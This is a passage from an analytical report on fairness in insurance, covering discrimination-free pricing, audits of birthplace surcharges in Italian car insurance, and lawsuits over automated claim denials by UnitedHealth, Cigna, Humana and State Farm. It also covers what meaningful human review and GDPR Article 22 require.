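The method keeps factors that matter in their own right. The 2022 paper includes an invented health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men and 85% of smokers are women, against 30% of non-smokers. A model that does not use sex predicts a claim frequency 30% higher for smokers than for non-smokers. The formula removes the part of this difference that is due to sex, leaving about 9%, which is the difference when both groups have the same mix of men and women.

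### Objections to the discrimination-free price

The insurer has to know the protected attribute in order to remove its effect. To calculate the €400, it needs separate estimates for the two groups, so it must record who belongs to which. Customers may not want to tell their insurer their ethnic origin, and a company that holds this information could misuse it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution, a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. On synthetic data, the network did much better than a model trained only on the customers with complete records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) offers another partial solution, for attributes that have been disguised to protect privacy. Both approaches still require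 the insurer to start with some protected data.

The corrected prices may also fail to cover total claims. In the smoking example, they would bring in about 1% too little, because the formula gives women who smoke, the costliest customers, less weight than their actual share of smokers. The insurer can correct this by raising all prices slightly.

Adverse selection is a more serious obstacle. If an insurer charges €400 everywhere, a rival using the blind model can offer €340 in area 1 and take its customers there. The first insurer is left with the customers in area 2, who cost €460 each, so an insurer cannot easily adopt the method alone. If the law required all insurers to use it, they would still want to avoid area 2, as they would avoid high-risk customers under a price cap. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on rating factors can cause adverse selection, but leave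 the economic consequences to others.

The method does not guarantee that protected groups pay the same on average, and it can even widen the gap, so some critics may object that it does too little. Suppose area 2 is safer, so that everyone there costs €150 less than in area 1. The blind prices become €340 in area 1 and €310 in area 2, and the first group pays on average €18 more than the second. The discrimination-free prices are €400 and €250, and the gap grows to €90. Under the blind prices, the proxy effect had offset most of the second group's advantage from living in the safer area.

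A legislator could instead require equal outcomes, but that conflicts with other aims. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the insurer knows the permitted facts. The obvious price still fails all three standard statistical tests of group fairness. One of these tests, statistical parity, requires prices to be independent of group membership. If the law required this, two insurers with different customers might have to drop different rating factors, even though the same facts predict claims for both.

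If customers in one group each have expected claims of €300 and customers in another each have €500, charging those exact amounts sorts them perfectly by group. A single price of €400 removes the sorting but puts every premium €100 away from the customer's expected claims. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) prove more generally, in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, that exact risk-based pricing requires a certain minimum difference in group make-up between price classes, and that reducing the difference below that minimum always makes some premiums less accurate. The size of the loss in accuracy depends on how the groups are spread across the classes, so a regulator cannot infer it from a single fairness score.

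Even detecting the problem is difficult. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes a test of 34 insurers in Illinois using average premiums by postcode. The test showed proxy discrimination at none of the insurers when it used a common formula for statistical error, but at all 34 when it used a corrected one. The researcher, Huang, presented the result as an illustration of the method, because the data covered neighbourhoods and the demographic details were inferred. Still, the choice of formula could decide who passes under rules such as Colorado's, which make insurers test their own models for bias.

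### Birthplace and Italian car insurance

The best evidence of direct discrimination by pricing software comes from Italy. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) invented 2,160 driver profiles and entered them on a popular comparison website in July 2020. They varied sex, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, mileage and claims history, and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. They could isolate the effect of birthplace by comparing profiles that differed only in birthplace. They also repeated some queries to measure how much prices changed for the same profile.

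Drivers born abroad paid more than drivers born in Milan. For the average of the five cheapest quotes, the median surcharge was €84 for a driver born in Ghana, €78 for Laos and €39 for Romania. Birth in Naples added €53. In extreme cases, the surcharge was €1,000. Sex made no difference at the median, although individual pairs of quotes often differed in either direction.

Some of the surcharges cannot be based on reliable claims statistics. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, too few for an insurer to estimate how well they drive. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use birthplace or sex, so insurers can apparently do business without them. Fabris and colleagues also collected 288 quotes directly from one insurer's website and found median surcharges above €100 for drivers born in Naples, Ghana or Laos, so the comparison website did not cause the difference, at least for that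 insurer.

Italian authorities had known about the practice for years. In 2010 a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer over a 30% surcharge. One company told the anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace to indicate where a driver had obtained a licence, although it could have asked drivers this directly. The office recommended equal premiums in 2012, and in 2014 the insurance supervisor, IVASS, invited companies to stop taking country of birth into account, but neither measure was binding.

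AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* repeated the method and identified four insurers whose quotes varied with birthplace, two of which replied. Genertel denied using birthplace and said that invented customers produce unreal profiles. This is a weak answer, because changing only the birthplace should not change the price even for an unreal profile. Mps said that people who live away from their place of birth have fewer accidents because they drive less and on quieter roads. That might explain some differences between Italian cities, but it implies that a driver born in Ghana should also get a discount.

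In a second audit, *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) ran 7,680 queries in January 2024 and found that a driver's birthplace still affected quotes. The cheapest quote for a driver born in Morocco was a median of €125 higher than for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan, and the average of the five cheapest was €252 higher. For a driver born in China, the differences were €103 and €128. When the researchers submitted the same profile twice, the prices agreed to within €5 in 98% of cases. The second audit used different countries and fewer companies than the first, so its larger figures do not show that discrimination has grown.

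The insurers would have overcharged the same drivers even if they had published their tariffs, but opacity hid the practice and probably prolonged it. AlgorithmWatch describes how Udo Enwereuzor, who is both Italian and Nigerian, discovered it in 2002 by phoning an insurer twice and giving a different nationality each time. He can no longer do this because online systems link his details to his tax code. He sued the insurer Linear, which stopped using the factor after a court decree in 2018.

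Customers also cannot tell which offers are missing from their results. In the first audit, 18-year-olds received an average of 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds received 9.8. In 26% of matched pairs, the company that was cheapest for the older driver was missing from the younger driver's results. This lack of transparency can be harmful by itself, because a customer who knew about the missing company might be able to approach it directly. Italian law requires insurers to offer compulsory motor cover to every driver.

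### Ethnicity and postcode in Britain

British insurers do not ask for a customer's ethnicity, so the argument in Britain is about whether other information, such as a name, acts as a proxy for it. Busca's *Algorithmic pricing in insurance* describes a BBC radio programme's finding that people with names common among ethnic minorities might receive higher car insurance quotes. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a parliamentary committee that it was aware of serious concerns.

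The most prominent attempt to measure the difference is *Discriminatory Pricing* (2022), in which the charity Citizens Advice examined about 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had come to it for debt advice. People of colour paid about £250 a year more on average than white people, a difference the charity called an "ethnicity penalty". These clients were not a random sample of drivers, and the records lacked some of the information insurers use to estimate risk, so Citizens Advice also collected quotes for invented customers. Within the same postcode, quotes did not differ significantly by ethnicity, but they were at least £280 higher in areas where people of colour were the majority. Citizens Advice reported that crime, road accidents and deprivation did not explain the gap. The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity to set prices.

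Both statements can be true. In the example of the two areas, the insurer never uses group membership, every customer in an area gets the same quote, and the second group still pays more. But an outsider who sees quotes of €340 and €460 cannot tell whether area 2 is more dangerous or the model uses it as a stand-in for the group.

Comparing premiums with claims in each area does not settle the matter either. In the example, average claims of €340 and €460 equal the blind prices, so a regulator making this comparison would find nothing wrong. The regulator would need claims data for each group within the same area, which insurers that do not record ethnicity cannot supply directly. In the British case, opacity leaves open whether the price difference is proxy discrimination, risk-based pricing or a mixture of the two, and publishing the postcode multipliers would not answer that question.

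### Charging more to customers who are unlikely to leave

The insurer's secrecy plays a larger role in the remaining disputes, which concern price optimisation. In 2013 the US insurer Allstate asked Maryland's insurance regulator to approve new car insurance rates. It had recalculated each customer's price based on risk, and proposed moving customers towards the new prices at different speeds. In *Suckers List*, The Markup and Consumer Reports (2020) analysed the records of more than 90,000 customers, which Allstate had submitted with the proposal.

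They found that, among customers whose premiums were too low for their risk, those who already spent the most could face increases of up to 20%, while the limit for others was about 5%. Customers whose premiums were too high would receive a reduction of no more than 0.5%, so a driver who paid $1,000 and should have paid $800 would save at most $5. Allstate said that its rates complied with state law and that the gradual changes were meant to limit disruption for customers. This may justify phasing in an increase, but few customers would be disrupted by receiving their full reduction at once.

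Maryland's regulator considered Allstate's plan discriminatory, and the company did not introduce it there. Customers could not have detected the scheme from their renewal notices, but the regulator could because Maryland requires insurers to file their rates. Disclosure to the regulator prevented the harm without any customer having to understand the model.

In Australia, the alleged harm lies partly in what the insurer told its customers. In August 2023 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued two subsidiaries of Insurance Australia Group (IAG) over home insurance sold under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. The companies had promised discounts for loyalty. ASIC alleged that they also used a model to estimate how likely each customer was to renew, and set higher premiums for those more likely to renew before subtracting the discount. If an insurer raises a premium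 from $1,000 to $1,100 because a customer is likely to stay and then deducts 10%, the customer pays $990, which is only $10 less than the original premium, although the notice shows a saving of $110.

IAG denied misleading customers and said it would defend the case. The law firm Slater and Gordon later filed a class action over the same discounts. If ASIC's account is right, the harm arose partly because customers didn't know how IAG set their premiums. They could have shopped around, but the promise of a discount gave them a reason not to. That promise would have been much less persuasive if IAG had honestly described how it calculated the premium. ASIC's case concerns misleading statements, and price optimisation without a false promise might have been lawful.

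European regulators have moved towards limiting differential pricing. EIOPA's 2023 supervisory statement on the practice covers non-life policies for which customers with similar risks and service costs pay different premiums. EIOPA singles out "price walking", which means repeatedly raising a customer's price at renewal because they seem unlikely to switch. It expects insurers to identify such practices when they design and review products, and to stop those that treat customers unfairly. The statement explains how national supervisors should apply existing EU rules on product design, and does not ban every price difference unrelated to risk.

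Since January 2022, a firmer UK rule has barred insurers from quoting a renewing home or motor customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer through the same channel. The FCA had estimated that 6 million home and motor customers were paying high margins in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their risk. It had tried disclosure first, requiring insurers from 2017 to print the previous year's premium on renewal notices.

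The ban also affects people who switch. Suppose an insurer needs €350 per customer on average, and charges new customers €300 and an equal number of renewing customers €400. If it charges everyone €350 instead, loyal customers save €50 and people who used to switch every year pay €50 more. Customers as a group gain only if margins or the costs of switching fall. The FCA predicted that they would, and estimated the savings at £4.2 billion over ten years. A simple before-and-after comparison of premiums cannot test this forecast, because repair costs pushed up British motor premiums sharply in 2022 and 2023 for both new and renewing customers.

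The rule is relatively easy to enforce because a supervisor can compare two prices for the same customer without deciding which rating factors are fair. For the same reason, it does not cover price optimisation that treats new and renewing customers alike. An insurer that expects people in a certain postcode not to compare quotes can still charge all of them more, subject to the FCA's broader fair value requirements.

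## Automated claims decisions and the meaning of human review

A customer who receives a high quote can try another insurer, but one whose claim is denied has already paid the premium and suffered the loss. A nursing home patient who is denied coverage may have only days to leave or start paying. Insurers usually respond to complaints about automated denials by saying that a person, often a doctor, made the final decision. How well this answers the complaint depends on what that person knew and how free they were to overrule the system.

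Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where patients have sued three large health insurers and homeowners have sued a fourth company over fraud screening. All four cases were still pending in the latest available court records from 2026, so most of what the plaintiffs say about the software remains an allegation.

### Four conditions for human review

Human review means that a person examines a decision and has the information, time, competence and authority to change it. A reviewer who lacks any of these will tend to approve whatever the software produced.

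The reviewer needs the facts of the case as well as the software's summary of them. If a language model misreads the date on a plumber's invoice in a burst-pipe claim, a claims handler who sees only that date will deny a valid claim, but one who opens the invoice will probably notice the mistake within a minute.

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, too little time to open a medical record.

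A competent reviewer has to understand both the subject of the claim and the software. Suppose a tool predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home because similar patients stayed for 17 days on average. If half of those patients left by day 12 and a tenth stayed for more than 40 days, the average is a poor guide to how long someone with an infected wound will need. To judge that claim, the reviewer has to understand wounds and know that the prediction is an average with a wide spread.

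Finally, the reviewer must be able to override the software's output without being punished. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth reportedly told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length its software predicted, or about four hours for a 17-day stay.

A reviewer who meets all four conditions may still agree with the software nearly every time if the software is nearly always right, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the review is meaningless. An insurer could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. Whether a decision was "solely" automated under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR depends on similar facts.

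### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans cover post-acute care, meaning rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, uses a tool called nH Predict from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility by comparing them with past patients.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the following year. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict overrode doctors' recommendations and that UnitedHealth relied on patients being too ill, poor or uninformed to appeal (Becker's ASC Review, *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth used AI to wrongfully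 deny claims*).

The 1% target comes from a 2023 report by Ross and Herman in STAT, a health news outlet, not from a court finding. They wrote that managers had tightened it from 3% the year before. If managers applied the target to an employee's average, one patient could stay longer than predicted only if another left earlier. Whether applied to each patient or to an average, the target would give staff a reason other than the patient's needs to follow the prediction.

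UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson said so when the families sued, and a UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the company does not use AI for "adverse coverage decisions". These statements could be literally true even if the plaintiffs are right about how the company operated. If a doctor signs every denial but knows the company expects stays to match the tool's prediction, the tool largely determines the result without formally making the decision.

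In 2025 the trial judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The families can therefore argue that the company broke its promise of human review, even if the predictions were accurate. According to the *Joint Status Report* (2025) that both sides filed, UnitedHealth maintains that Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the mandatory appeals process, and that they sued the wrong party.

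In March 2026 the families won access to much of the evidence on how the tool worked in practice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's goals and expected benefits, and on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records for the staff who made recommendations on post-acute care, which should show whether any of them were penalized for departing from the prediction. But the magistrate judge did not require it to produce the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines behind the tool, so the families may learn how managers used nH Predict without being able to test its accuracy.

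The case has since moved towards class certification, in which a judge decides whether the named families can represent everyone in their position. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. The families want to recover part of their premiums, on the theory that they paid for review by doctors and did not get it. In August the two sides were arguing over UnitedHealth's late attempt to invoke a doctrine that protects officially filed rates from such claims. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families' lawyers objected that the company had known about the premium theory for months.

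Humana faces a similar lawsuit, filed in Kentucky in December 2023. The lead plaintiff, JoAnne Barrows, was 86 when she broke her leg. Her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks, and she alleges that Humana ended her coverage after two because it relied on nH Predict. If so, the doctor's instruction was in the file and should have been enough for any reviewer who read it to continue her coverage. Humana said at the time that it keeps human decision-making "in the loop" whenever it uses such tools, but that phrase doesn't show whether any of the four conditions was met. Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* lists claims including breach of contract and insurance bad faith. Humana answered the complaint in September 2025, and the court was still issuing scheduling orders in July 2026.

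### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna pays for that procedure. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the system refers the claim to a doctor for denial. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors described signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

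At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. In that time, the doctors could have given two minutes each to at most 3,000 claims, or 1%, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a sorting tool for certain low-cost tests and procedures, that it is not AI, and that it runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The last point is true of the treatment under review, although the patient may then receive the bill. A Cigna spokesperson also told Healthcare Brew that the company does not use AI to deny claims. A table that matches codes is a rule engine, so this may well be accurate. It does not answer the complaint, however, because the doctors would have lacked time and information whether the flag came from a neural network or a printed list.

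Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, and Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists 26 major filings since then. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order of Dismissal* (2026) removed only one plaintiff, who had agreed to withdraw, and two named plaintiffs remain. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class certification by 29 October 2026, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and Cigna's witnesses are testifying once for both cases.

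### State Farm and extra scrutiny of Black homeowners

The State Farm case concerns software that allegedly decides which customers' claims go to a human reviewer. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, allege that the company's fraud-screening tools send Black customers' claims for additional scrutiny more often than white customers'. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Huskey v. State Farm*, Wynn alleges that her claim took months longer than a neighbour's, required more paperwork and led to a smaller payment.

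Their statistical evidence is a survey of about 800 homeowners in the Midwest. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to say they were asked for extra paperwork, and 20% more likely to need more than three meetings with State Farm staff, Courthouse News reported. The survey can show a difference in treatment, but not whether software, employees or different kinds of damage caused it. Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that State Farm denies the allegations and argues that they lack support.

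The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful, even if nobody intended to discriminate, when it burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. In September 2023 the court dismissed two of their claims under the Fair Housing Act but let the main one continue, finding that they had plausibly connected the survey to claims-processing algorithms.

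The next step was to find out which algorithms State Farm used. In February 2024 the judge supervising the exchange of evidence (discovery) noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The judge ordered the parties to identify the tools before examining their effects. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* records that the court refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure in January 2025, and that discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after the complaint. The customers could not have shown from their own correspondence that software had played any part.

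Requiring a person to approve every denial would not help these plaintiffs, who complain about delay and paperwork. Flagged customers already deal with more people than other customers do. A useful check would compare, for each race, how often the tool flags customers with how often investigators then find fraud.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and news reports have often repeated the figure. It is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The complaint says about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% is based on a very small share of denials.

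Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials and patients appeal 0.2% of them. Of those 200 appeals, 180 succeed and 20 fail. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials. From the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (180 mistakes), if all the unexamined denials were correct, to 99.98% (99,980 mistakes), if all of them were wrong.

The same calculation works for any group of denials. If a is the share of denials appealed and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate lies between a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r). KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

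| | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

Even with nearly sixty times as many appeals, the range narrows only slightly. These bounds also assume that every appeal reaches the right answer and that every reversal corrects a mistake. Sometimes a denial is reversed because the doctor supplies a record missing from the first request, or because the insurer gives up when fighting costs more than paying. The lowest possible rate would then be even lower.

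It is also not safe to guess where in the range the true figure lies. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the overturn rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to appeal, which would make it too low.

Clarkson Law Firm, which represents patients against all three health insurers, now advertises an error rate of approximately 80%, based on the same inference as the plaintiffs' earlier figure. Politicians also blur the distinction between appealed denials and all denials. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites a 2018 government report as finding that 75% of denied Medicare Advantage requests "were overturned on appeal", and a 2026 report as giving a figure of 95% for post-acute care. A hurried reader could easily take these as shares of all denials, but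 in the 2018 report, patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of denials.

A random sample of all denials, appealed or not, can show how often insurers wrongly deny requests. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department took such a sample and had doctors and coding experts examine about 250 requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week of June 2019. They found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That is much lower than any of the overturn rates, but if it still holds today, these insurers wrongly deny hundreds of thousands of requests a year.

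That sample cannot show how accurate nH Predict is, because UnitedHealth says it began using the tool on 1 July 2019, a few weeks after the sample was taken. To test the tool, independent doctors would need to review a random sample of about 1,070 denials that followed its predictions, which would give a margin of error of three percentage points. They should see the records available at the time but not the insurer's decision, and a second doctor should check each case because doctors disagree. They would also have to review denials made without the tool to find out whether it had made decisions worse. To reliably distinguish an error rate of 13% from one of 20%, they would need about 440 denials made with the tool and 440 made without it.

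### The Senate's findings on denial rates

*Refusal of Recovery*, a majority staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, was published in October 2024. It used internal data the subcommittee obtained from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, the report found, and its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. In 2022, Humana denied requests for post-acute care at more than 16 times its overall denial rate.

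The magistrate judge in the UnitedHealth case cited the report as confirming that the company's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase supports the families' demand for documents but does not show that the tool caused it. UnitedHealth gave the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, so the tool cannot explain denials there. The figure for nursing facilities is more relevant, but it counts refused requests for authorisation, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about coverage that UnitedHealth cut short after patients had moved in. UnitedHealth said the report misrepresented its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

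The subcommittee also found that a UnitedHealth working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct its weakest denials before patients appealed, or to concentrate denials on people unlikely to appeal, whose denials would not count toward the overturn rate unless they appealed. The report does not establish that UnitedHealth did either.

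### Federal and state rules on who may deny care

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have generally had to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. They must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare added that an algorithm may help predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.

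California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make those decisions. The tool must base its conclusions on the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely on data about groups.

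Other states word their rules differently. Texas bars the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial. This rule is easier to satisfy because an employee's brief glance could provide a second basis.

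State laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers' health plans that pay claims from their own funds, so SB 1120 would not have protected Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California.

### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely asked doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 the federal government began requiring it for 41 types of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The list includes steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies, one in each state, review the requests with the help of AI.

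These companies earn a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. CMS, the government agency that runs Medicare, says it designed the payments to discourage wrongful denials. A licensed clinician must review each denial, and doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like. According to the National Law Review, a company receives nothing for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request and gets approval within 120 days, and it must return the money if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal. Records obtained by the EFF, a digital-rights group, show that low quality scores also reduce the payment, but only by 5% to 10%.

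Suppose a company receives 10% of savings (an invented rate) and reviews a request for a $1,000 injection. It earns nothing if it approves the request and $100 if it issues a denial that stands. The largest quality penalty would cut this to $90. If doctors reversed 9.3% of denials, as in Medicare Advantage, the company would earn about $91 per denial on average before any penalty. These safeguards make denials less profitable, but a denial still pays more than an approval. CMS could remove this incentive by paying a flat fee for each review, and it already pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews.

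The launch went badly. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of documents that the EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports on a second batch of records, which included letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases had been waiting up to 23 days for a decision letter, although the company had agreed to decide within three. CMS also wrote that Arizona's company had sent no decision letters and that Virtix had sent blank or incomplete ones. A doctor who receives a blank letter cannot tell what to correct before resubmitting. The New Jersey company accepted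 full responsibility, while Arizona's blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Georgetown University Center on Health Insurance Reforms), which cites *The Washington Post*. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, or about 58%. This is some of the best available evidence that reviewers can depart from a system's output. But the first stage may approve only obvious cases and pass on the rest, in which case the physicians were not overruling anything.

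The first study of the pilot's effects on care appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Neprash, Barnett and their colleagues compared electronic health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The differences shrank in the second three of those months.

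The pilot probably caused the drop, since services that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, as Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. He adds that the records were not limited to Medicare patients, which may have diluted the measured effect. Neprash said that the key question of whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary remains unanswered. The study also counts treatments, not denials. Some doctors may have stopped submitting requests because of the paperwork, and no clinician would have reviewed those cases.

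The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left it running and is due to expire on 11 December.

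### Whether a clinician's signature is enough

Most of these rules rely on a qualified person's signature. Cigna's doctors were qualified and signed their denials, but if ProPublica's account is accurate, they reviewed almost none of the 300,000 claims they denied.

A signature requirement helps most with the reviewer's competence, because the law can specify the licence and field of expertise the signer must have. Rules such as California's also list the information the decision must take into account, but a signature does not prove that the signer opened the file. None of the rules described here sets a minimum time for review. Undark (2026) describes federal deadlines that took effect for most public health plans in January 2026. These deadlines put pressure on insurers to decide faster, so an insurer that does not hire more reviewers may give each case less attention.

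Authority is the hardest condition to secure by law. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement comes closest, but a medical director can formally meet it while working towards a target like the one reported at naviHealth. Under WISeR, the clinician who reviews a denial works for a company that earns more if the denial stands. Legislators could address this by forbidding insurers to evaluate or pay reviewers according to how often they deny claims or agree with the software.

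Insurers can fairly object that careful review is expensive. If doctors had spent ten minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials, the work would have taken 50,000 hours instead of 100. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that is $25 per claim, a large sum to spend on checking a cheap test. But insurers could pay claims for cheap tests without review and reserve denials for claims that justify ten minutes of a doctor's time.

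A regulator could check how people review automated claims decisions without understanding the model. The insurer's systems can log which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and whether the reviewer changed the result. Any targets set for reviewers are in the insurer's personnel files. The patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna have spent about three years in court trying to obtain such records.

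## When the law treats an insurer's decision as automated

The patients suing American insurers want to know how far reviewers relied on software, because the companies had promised decisions by doctors. In the European Union, the extent of that reliance can determine whether an insurer may make the decision at all. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

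In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. An insurer can therefore break it even if no customer complains, although the wording might suggest that customers have to object before the right protects them. Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, describes the judgment as the Court's first on Article 22 and expects it to affect insurance as well as lending.

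### The three parts of the Article 22 test

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because of recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that helps courts interpret its rules. One of the recital's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is hard to distinguish from an automatic refusal of insurance.

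Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on human review. In guidelines first issued in 2017, EU data protection regulators said that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar approach in 2023 to Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud, and found that the company's human involvement was little more than symbolic. Article 22 does not mention AI, so a decision made by a rule engine can qualify as easily as one made by a neural network.

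Cancelling a policy has a legal effect because it ends the customer's rights under the contract. The term "similarly significant" is much vaguer. The factors in the regulators' guidelines are how far a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something. The guidelines mention prices high enough to effectively bar someone from a product, but don't specify an amount.

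### Exceptions, safeguards and health data

An insurer may still make a decision that meets the test if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has given explicit consent.

Consent is a rather fragile exception, though it looks like the simplest, because the customer must be free to refuse it and can withdraw it later. An insurer will struggle to show that consent was free if it offers no other way to apply, and if it offers an underwriter as the alternative, it still has to employ underwriters.

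Under the contract and consent exceptions, the insurer must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain the same safeguards, along with measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Customers gain extra rights to information.

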